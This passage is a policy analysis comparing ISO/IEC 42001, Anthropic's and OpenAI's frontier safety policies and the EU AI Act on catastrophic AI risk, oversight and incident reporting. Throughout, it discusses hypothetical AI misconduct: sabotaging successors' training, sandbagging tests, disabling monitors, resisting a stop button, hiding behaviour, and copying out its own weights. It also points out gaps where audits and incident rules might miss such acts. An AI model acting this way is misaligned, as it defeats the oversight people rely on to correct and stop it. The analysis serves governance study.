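Replacing the scores with expected losses would correct the ranking, but the firm would still have too little reason to act. Its owners can lose at most the $5 billion the firm is worth, so their expected loss from the catastrophe is $5 million a year. Other people bear the remaining $45 million. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe. It saves society $25 million a year on average but the owners only $2.5 million, so a firm that considers only its owners' losses will not buy it.

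The impact assessment helps somewhat because the firm must record harm to outsiders, but it does not make the firm pay for that harm. A firm can also adopt a rule that any risk with a severity of 5 goes to the board, whatever its total score. That would be sensible, but an auditor could accept a register without it, provided the firm followed its own method.

### The four questions

ISO/IEC 42001 has no category for any of the six risks in this comparison. An organisation can add them in its impact assessment, as it can in NIST's Map function.

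ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a customer or a law requires it, but an organisation that wants to keep its certificate must assess its risks, treat those that meet its own criteria for action, and keep records. It has to reduce a catastrophic risk only if it has identified that risk and the risk meets those criteria.

On the third question, the life-cycle controls apply well before release, and a developer can include internal use in the scope, though it can also leave out its research models. The answer to the fourth question is yes, because the organisation must assess risks in advance and correct failures in its management system even when they hurt nobody. However, the standard does not require the organisation to report a near miss to a regulator.

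### One company, two documents

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January that it was one of the first frontier developers to obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, an accredited certification firm, issued the certificate. Anthropic called the certification independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes the certification in an entry created or renewed on 21 October 2025. Neither the announcement nor the listing gives the certificate's scope, so a customer cannot tell from them whether it covers models that only Anthropic's staff use.

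Anthropic manages catastrophic risk through a different document, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This voluntary policy, in force since 8 July, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what the company plans to do at each. California and New York now require large developers to publish a similar framework, but Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in separate documents.

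| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A management system, within boundaries the company chooses | All publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered |
| Categories | 38 controls, sorted by organisational task | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI, one for automated research |
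| Thresholds | The company's own risk criteria, which it need not publish | Published descriptions of capabilities |
| Outside check | An accredited certifier audits the system | A yearly review of procedure, and expert review of risk reports in some cases |
| Public evidence | The certificate | The policy, redacted risk reports and reviewers' comments |

The word "catastrophic" means different things in different Anthropic documents. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, it refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", with no numerical threshold. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore fall under the compliance framework but outside the Responsible Scaling Policy.

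A model crosses the first of the two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic plans to maintain safeguards that include filters against dangerous requests, tests for ways around those filters, and security against theft of the model.

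Loss of control falls mainly under the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This covers systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The threshold is specific and applies before release, but it is so high that an agent that deleted a customer's database would fall far below it.

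The policy also leaves much out, with no threshold for large-scale cyberattack, harmful interaction among agents, or gradual loss of human influence. It partly addresses concentration of power. The threshold for automated research mentions disruption to the global balance of power, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry restrict what insiders, including a company's chief executive, could do with such systems. Anthropic has other policies for other harms, and says it wants to keep this one focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

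For the risks it does cover, the policy produces far more detail than a register entry, which on a five-by-five matrix would reduce each risk to two numbers, one for likelihood and one for impact. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

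### How binding is the policy?

Anthropic made a stronger promise in early versions of its policy. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

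Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, concedes that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, and adds that the company could always revise the policy. The new version is probably more candid about what Anthropic would do under competitive pressure, but it is also weaker when an outsider would most want a promise to hold.

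Version 3.4 still requires delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it proceeds. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. Otherwise the chief executive and a designated officer usually decide. If a risk report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it.

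Outside checks are the policy's clearest advantage over certification, although one of them resembles an ISO audit. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to examine whether it kept its main procedural commitments. This review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic (2026) records that its own review of the policy's first year found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. It judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. A procedural audit would easily catch the late evaluations but might not catch the weak tests, which could have missed a dangerous ability.

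Expert reviewers look at the substance of a company's report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received a private version of the August report and other internal data to assess the section on automated research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for such research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, models that normally improve ninefold in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, would have to improve 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.

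METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, which the public version gave only as less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

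According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

Both statements can be true, but it is unclear whether the forecast alone triggers the policy's requirement for external review. Anthropic must obtain that review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that it has concluded crosses the threshold. A forecast about the company's progress does not clearly make any existing model highly capable. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

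The reviewers also face limits on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions. For anyone trying to judge catastrophic risk, a published disagreement with gaps in the evidence is still more useful than an ISO certificate, which provides no information about the models themselves.

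Anthropic has since gone further than its thresholds clearly required. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI may improve itself, but he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. A pause on general release does not settle what staff do with unreleased models, and Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to appear first in that internal use.

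### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed its April 2025 version, which replaced a December 2023 draft, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They matched the risks that OpenAI prioritised for evaluation to the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. They then examined what the text allows, encourages, requests, demands or refuses for the chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

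OpenAI prioritised three areas for systematic evaluation: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Coggins and colleagues found that these correspond to parts of three of the 24 subdomains (12.5%): cyberattacks and weapons (4.2), dangerous capabilities (7.2) and governance failure (6.5). Governance failure is included because self-improving AI could outpace oversight. For another three subdomains, including AI pursuing its own goals (7.1), the framework includes requests for some research but not for systematic evaluation. OpenAI can choose whether to evaluate the risks in the remaining 18.

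Those 18 include multi-agent risks, concentration of power and loss of human agency, which correspond to the three less established risks in this comparison. OpenAI's selection criteria partly explain this. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Gradual loss of human influence might well be irremediable, but it is hard to measure.

The 12.5% figure is easy to misuse. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so one would not expect it to cover every form of toxic content. OpenAI also tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and deception, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge. The framework may also omit a good deal within a subdomain that counts as covered. For example, it calls for evaluation for chemical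 and biological weapons, but only research on nuclear and radiological ones.

The argument about guarantees depends on who can overrule whom at OpenAI. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources, and can reject its recommendations or act without it. The board may reverse these decisions but does not have to. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

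Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requires no evaluation or mitigation. Some of their supporting points are weak. They say OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, partly because it dropped that label from the framework, but dropping a label does little to encourage release. They also describe the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, citing a 2024 announcement. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI made it independent.

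In the model that Coggins and colleagues use, a demand is something nobody can work around, and they stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Almost any voluntary policy, including Anthropic's, would fail that standard, so the absence of demands does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. The details about who can overrule whom are more useful, because a company can change them. For example, OpenAI could require the board's approval whenever the chief executive rejects a safety recommendation. The findings apply only to the April 2025 version of the framework.

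## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act is binding law, unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the developers' own policies. Most of its duties fall on *providers*, which develop AI systems and sell them or put them to use under their own name. Some fall on *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. How much either has to do depends mainly on what the system is for. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, describe four tiers:

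- **Prohibited practices**, such as social scoring and systems that manipulate vulnerable people. In July 2026 the EU added AI that makes intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for these new bans.
- **High-risk systems**, such as tools for hiring, credit scoring or medical diagnosis. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.
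- **Transparency duties** for systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators. People need to know that they are dealing with AI.
- **Everything else**, such as spam filters and AI in video games, with few duties or none.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk.

### A hiring tool and a coding agent

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain when an AI system counts as high-risk. One route is through products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. If that law requires an outside assessment of the product, an AI system is high-risk when it is the product or a safety component of it.

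A system can also qualify as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count.

A tool that screens CVs enters by this second route, in four steps:

1. The provider describes what the tool is for in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This description fixes the *intended purpose*, which here is to rank job applicants.
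2. Annex III lists the recruitment and selection of people, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
3. The provider checks the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use it, and a tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics would normally count as profiling.
4. The provider cannot escape by leaving the last word to a recruiter. As Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final one.

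A software company might sell an agent that maintains other businesses' code. The agent can change files, install programs, use the internet and work for hours without supervision. The contracts and sales material consistently restrict it to software maintenance. It is not high-risk, because it is not part of a regulated product and maintaining ordinary business software is not on the list. The next version would be classified the same way even if it were ten times better at breaking into computers.

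An agent marketed as an all-purpose assistant could count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, its intended purpose would include the listed high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. Some very capable agents will therefore count as high-risk, but only because somebody might use them for a listed purpose such as screening job applicants. Their providers can avoid the classification by describing the product more narrowly. A customer who then turns a coding agent into a hiring tool takes on the provider's duties. Even the final version of the guidelines will not bind the courts.

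### Why the Act starts from intended purpose

According to *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the Act regulates AI through the EU's existing product safety system. That system starts from a product's intended purpose because nobody can make a product safe for every use. A ladder maker, for example, can state that a ladder is for one person of up to 150 kilograms, test it at that load and print a warning. An inspector can then repeat the test.

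The same reasoning applies to much of AI. An image classifier that is wrong 5% of the time is fine for sorting holiday photos but may be dangerous for finding tumours, so an error rate means little unless the system's purpose is known.

The Act also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, so a maker cannot ignore the obvious ways customers use its system. It defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

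Unlike a ladder, a general-purpose model has many uses and can act by itself. It brings all its abilities into every product that contains it, so a coding agent can attack a network even if its marketing materials don't mention networks.

### Article 9: managing risk

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented process, throughout the system's life, for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

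The provider of the CV-screening tool would first look for risks that arise when the tool is used as intended. It might find that the tool marks down people with career breaks, many of them mothers. It would then consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everybody below a certain score without reading their applications. It would fix what risks it can in the design, add controls for the rest, and give employers instructions and training. It would also test the tool before selling it and keep looking for new risks afterwards.

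"Health" and "safety" are broad enough to include a catastrophe, since an engineered pandemic is a risk to health. But the provider only has to consider risks tied to the particular system and its foreseeable uses. If the hiring tool has an open chat box on top of a powerful model, one could argue that a user asking it about pathogens is foreseeable. The provider of the coding agent does not have to do this analysis at all.

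The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives examples of the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties, and a lack of transparency. Unpredictable behaviour comes closest to loss of control, though the phrase would equally cover a tool that gives the same applicant different scores on different days.

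### Article 14: does human oversight cover loss of control?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behaviour
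- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

Deployers have duties too. VDE, a German technology association, lists among them suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

Article 14 requires providers to preserve people's ability to oversee and stop high-risk systems, which is almost exactly the ability they would lose in a loss-of-control scenario. In that sense it addresses the risk, and more firmly than NIST, which only suggests an off switch. Once the rules apply, a provider that sells a high-risk system nobody can stop will be breaking the law even if the system has hurt no one.

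However, Article 14 assumes that a person with the right information and a stop button can control the system. This is nearly always true of the CV-screening tool, which produces a ranking and does nothing more until a recruiter acts. The recruiter has hours to question the ranking, can read the CVs instead, and can close the program without it resisting. The most likely failure is that the recruiter stops paying attention, which is why Article 14 lists automation bias.

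The assumption is weaker for the hiring agent from earlier sections, which can send email and run code. It could send a thousand rejections before anyone noticed, and nobody can reverse an email that an applicant has already read. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on this problem, covering reaction time, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

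A system that works against its overseers is harder to control, because the stop button, like NIST's off switch, is of little use if the system hides its behaviour or has already copied itself elsewhere.

A strict regulator could argue that people do not "effectively" oversee a system that can override its own stop button. Article 14 supports that argument because it requires oversight measures to match the system's level of autonomy. But the regulator would need a way to show that a system can do this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes the standards for such testing as still in development. The draft oversight standard has clauses on testing for automation bias and on moving to a safe state, but no heading about systems that resist intervention.

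### The case for regulating by use

The European Commission defends the short list of high-risk uses as targeted and proportionate because it spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden. This argument has considerable merit. A woman whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects is an identifiable person with legal rights, and a regulator can specify what equal treatment means, test the tool and order the provider to fix it.

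Defenders can also point out that the same Act has a separate chapter on catastrophic risk, aimed at the few companies that train the most capable models. Dangerous capabilities come largely from the model, and its developer is in the best position to test for them. The Commission also reviews Annex III every year and can add uses if certain conditions hold.

The argument about known harms is convincing. The argument from the separate chapter is less complete, because a model's developer does not control everything that makes an agent dangerous. Bengio and colleagues' conditions for severe loss of control include an environment that gives the system an opportunity, and another company often supplies that environment. When a software firm builds its coding agent on another company's model, the model's developer may have duties concerning the model, but the high-risk rules impose no duties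 on the firm that gives the agent administrator access to a customer's servers.

The Commission could try to close this gap by adding software maintenance to Annex III. That would cover the agent, but also many harmless programming tools, because the list doesn't distinguish them by capability.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Articles 9 and 14 do not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did this because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

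The Commission had contributed to the delay. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the classification guidelines were due on 2 February. The draft appeared on 19 May. The article also reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause.

A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may not last long for software whose provider often replaces the underlying model, but it gives providers a reason to launch before the rules begin.

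Other parts of the Act already apply, including the prohibitions and most transparency duties. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's AI literacy, but the Omnibus removed the duty to ensure a sufficient level of it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that national market surveillance authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August, so enforcement can begin wherever a member state has set up its authority.

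### Which risks the standards cover

The Act's requirements are general, and companies will look to standards for the details. The European Files reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Providers have a strong incentive to follow them because, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, a system that conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

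One of these standards, on quality management systems, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the others below as under development.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
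| EN 18286 | Quality management | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under development, July 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* standard (2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only where that damage can affect people. CEN and CENELEC state that it is not for managing risks to the organisation itself. That makes it better than a company risk register that mainly records the chance of lawsuits. However, providers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the draft specifies no acceptable level.

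None of the titles on Luxembourg's list mentions loss of control, weapons or interaction among agents. The list does include cybersecurity, but the Act's cybersecurity requirement is about protecting AI systems from attackers and does not cover attacks carried out by AI systems.

### What this tier does about the six risks

The high-risk rules don't mention any of the six risks in this comparison. From December 2027, they impose a legal duty that regulators can enforce, but only for systems that have a listed use or are part of a regulated product.

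The answer to the third question is mixed. A provider must finish much of its risk work before it sells the system or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes a company's own use of it, so an AI developer that screens its own applicants with its own tool is covered. Its internal coding agents are not covered, because the Act doesn't list their use as high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before release. On the fourth question, Articles 9 and 14 apply before any harm occurs, but the duty to report a serious incident begins only after harm has happened.

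| Risk | Nearest provision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Article 9, as a risk to health | Must be a foreseeable misuse of a high-risk system |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Cybersecurity requirement | Protects the system, not its potential victims |
| Loss of control | Article 14 | Assumes that the system does not resist |
| Harmful interaction among agents | Foreseeable misuse, which includes interaction with other AI | At least one agent must be high-risk |
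| Extreme concentration of power | Listed uses in policing, biometrics and elections | Assesses one system at a time |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Automation bias in Article 14 | Concerns individual overseers |

The Commission's draft guidelines treat several linked agents as one system if they serve a listed purpose together. This stops a provider from splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts, but it does not require anyone to study what unrelated agents might do when they interact.

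The Act goes further than NIST or ISO on concentration of power, because Annex III includes tools that a government could use to entrench itself. But classifying a tool as high-risk does not prohibit it. A government could make its facial recognition, predictive policing and border screening systems comply one by one, and no provider would have to assess how much power the systems together gave the government.

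## The EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk

The high-risk rules did not cover the coding agent in the previous section because of the purpose its provider sells it for, however capable its model was. Another chapter of the AI Act applies to models based on their capability. It places duties on the company that trains the model, regardless of what other companies build with it, and is the part of the Act that most resembles a list of catastrophic risks.

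### Which models count

The chapter depends on the term *systemic risk*. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
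- It can spread at scale across the *value chain*, meaning the companies that build on a model and their customers.

Unlike California's SB 53, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. An engineered pandemic would meet it, but so might damage to elections that kills nobody. The first feature is the most restrictive. For instance, a provider could argue that its model's biased answers are not a systemic risk because much weaker models give biased answers too.

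A company would struggle to tell from this wording whether its model counts, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs a million billion of these per second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. The European AI Office enforces this chapter for the Commission. According to the law firm Steptoe, it generally treats models that produce text, speech, images or video as general-purpose once their training reaches 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

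The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, so the Act allows corrections in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology advances.

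### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page reproduces the first two, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the third.

- **Evaluate the model** with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- **Assess and mitigate systemic risks** at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use.
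- **Track and report serious incidents** to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- **Protect the model** and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Publishing a model openly does not remove these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, open-source developers are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk.

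Article 55 does not list dangerous capabilities or set a test procedure. Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote for the Commission. The chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof that they have met the law. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

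### Four specified risks and a longer list

Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to design or acquire.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
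- **Harmful manipulation.** Somebody could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three are close to the Frontier Model Forum's consensus, so most large developers already had tests for them, but the fourth goes beyond that consensus.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from the five interests in the legal definition and draw on a list of examples, which includes major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, and threats to privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. They then decide which of these risks the model could cause and which are systemic. A company that applies the "specific to high-impact capabilities" test strictly could identify few of them as systemic.

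Samwald and colleagues provide three lists of possible sources of systemic risk, which researchers have since used to check what public benchmarks measure. The first has 14 *capabilities*, or things a model can do, such as evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, automating AI research, and recognising that someone is testing it. The second has ten *propensities*, or things a model tends to do, such as seeking power, resisting changes to its goals, ignoring the law, and colluding with other AI systems. The third has 13 features of a model and its surroundings, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight, and weak security.

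The three lists closely match Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for severe loss of control. NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's own high-risk rules contain very little of what is on these lists.

### One risk from identification to release

Under the Code, a developer that wants to release a model able to work on software for days without supervision would handle the risk of loss of control in five steps.

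1. **Identify the risk.** Nobody has to argue for including loss of control, because it is one of the specified risks. The developer writes scenarios for how it could happen. In one, the model might tamper with the tests of its successor. The developer chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are appropriate to the risk.
2. **Analyse it.** Staff collect outside evidence, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Their methods must bring out the model's full abilities and minimise the chance that it deceives them, for example by sandbagging. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and 20 working days is an appropriate period for most tests. Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless it is similar to one that the developer already considers safe or an early search finds nobody suitable.
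3. **Decide whether it is acceptable.** The developer compares the results with criteria it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.
4. **Reduce it if necessary.** If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards or restricts the release, and then repeats the assessment.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** By the time of release, the developer gives the Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 working days if it receives an interim report. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report every six months.

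In the third step, the developer sets its own limits on risk. For each specified risk, it must define measurable *tiers*, which are levels of risk based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The Code does not specify where any tier begins or which one is too dangerous.

For example, testers might give the model 1,000 chances to switch off a monitoring program in a simulated network, and it might succeed in three. A developer that tolerates success in up to 1% of attempts would pass the model, while one with a limit of 0.1% would have to stop and add safeguards. Both could be following the Code if they could justify their limits. NIST and ISO also let the organisation set the limit, but neither requires it to defend its choice to a regulator.

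The fourth step is a clear improvement on Article 14, which assumes that a person with a stop button can control the system. The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and one of its required security objectives is to reduce the risk that a model steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Code suggests running models in sandboxes, isolated environments with limited access to other systems. Its examples of safety measures include defences against a model's ability to subvert other safeguards.

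Signatories assess risk throughout a model's life. Before release, they can rely on lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training, but they must complete the full process at least once before putting the model on the market. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before assessing it fully, unless a lighter test prompts a full assessment sooner.

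### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes.

**Death or serious harm to health.** If an AI medical assistant recommends a wrong dose and the patient dies, the death counts. The word "indirectly" means that it can still count even if a doctor decided to follow the advice.

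A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 would probably not count, because engineers restored the service.

The definition covers infringements of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and it does not require the infringement to be serious. A hiring tool illegally rejecting a woman because of her sex could be enough.

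A deleted database might count as serious harm to property or the environment if a court treated data as property and the loss was large enough.

Each of the four outcomes requires harm to have occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition therefore leaves out near misses. A model that disables its monitors for a week but hurts nobody may not count as a serious incident, even though one unlawful job rejection may. If an agent broke into another company's network and exposed personal data, the incident might still qualify under the third outcome.

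In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also argue that the definition is too narrow because it excludes many harms most people would call serious. They add that nobody has to combine the reports sent to different EU authorities or share them with the public.

Barring exceptional circumstances, the Code's deadlines for the first report run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

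| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

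#### When a model copies itself

The five-day deadline matters most for loss of control. The Code uses "(self-)exfiltration" for cases in which a model or an unauthorised person accesses the weights or transfers them from secure storage. This would include a model copying itself to a rented server.

Whether the developer would have to report the copying is less clear. If staff found and deleted the copy an hour later, before it had done anything, there would be no death, no disruption and probably no infringement of anyone's rights. The copying might count as serious harm to property, although the developer would still have the original. The reporting commitment applies to "serious incidents", and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over competing readings. On that reading, the five-day deadline applies only when the copying leads to one of the four outcomes.

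The opposite reading also has some support. Samwald and colleagues mention self-exfiltration by name, which would be odd if it almost never counted, and they ask readers to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. A cautious company would report the copy, but a company that did not want to would have a good argument. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not resolve the question, because it covers high-risk systems and expressly leaves out the Article 55 duty.

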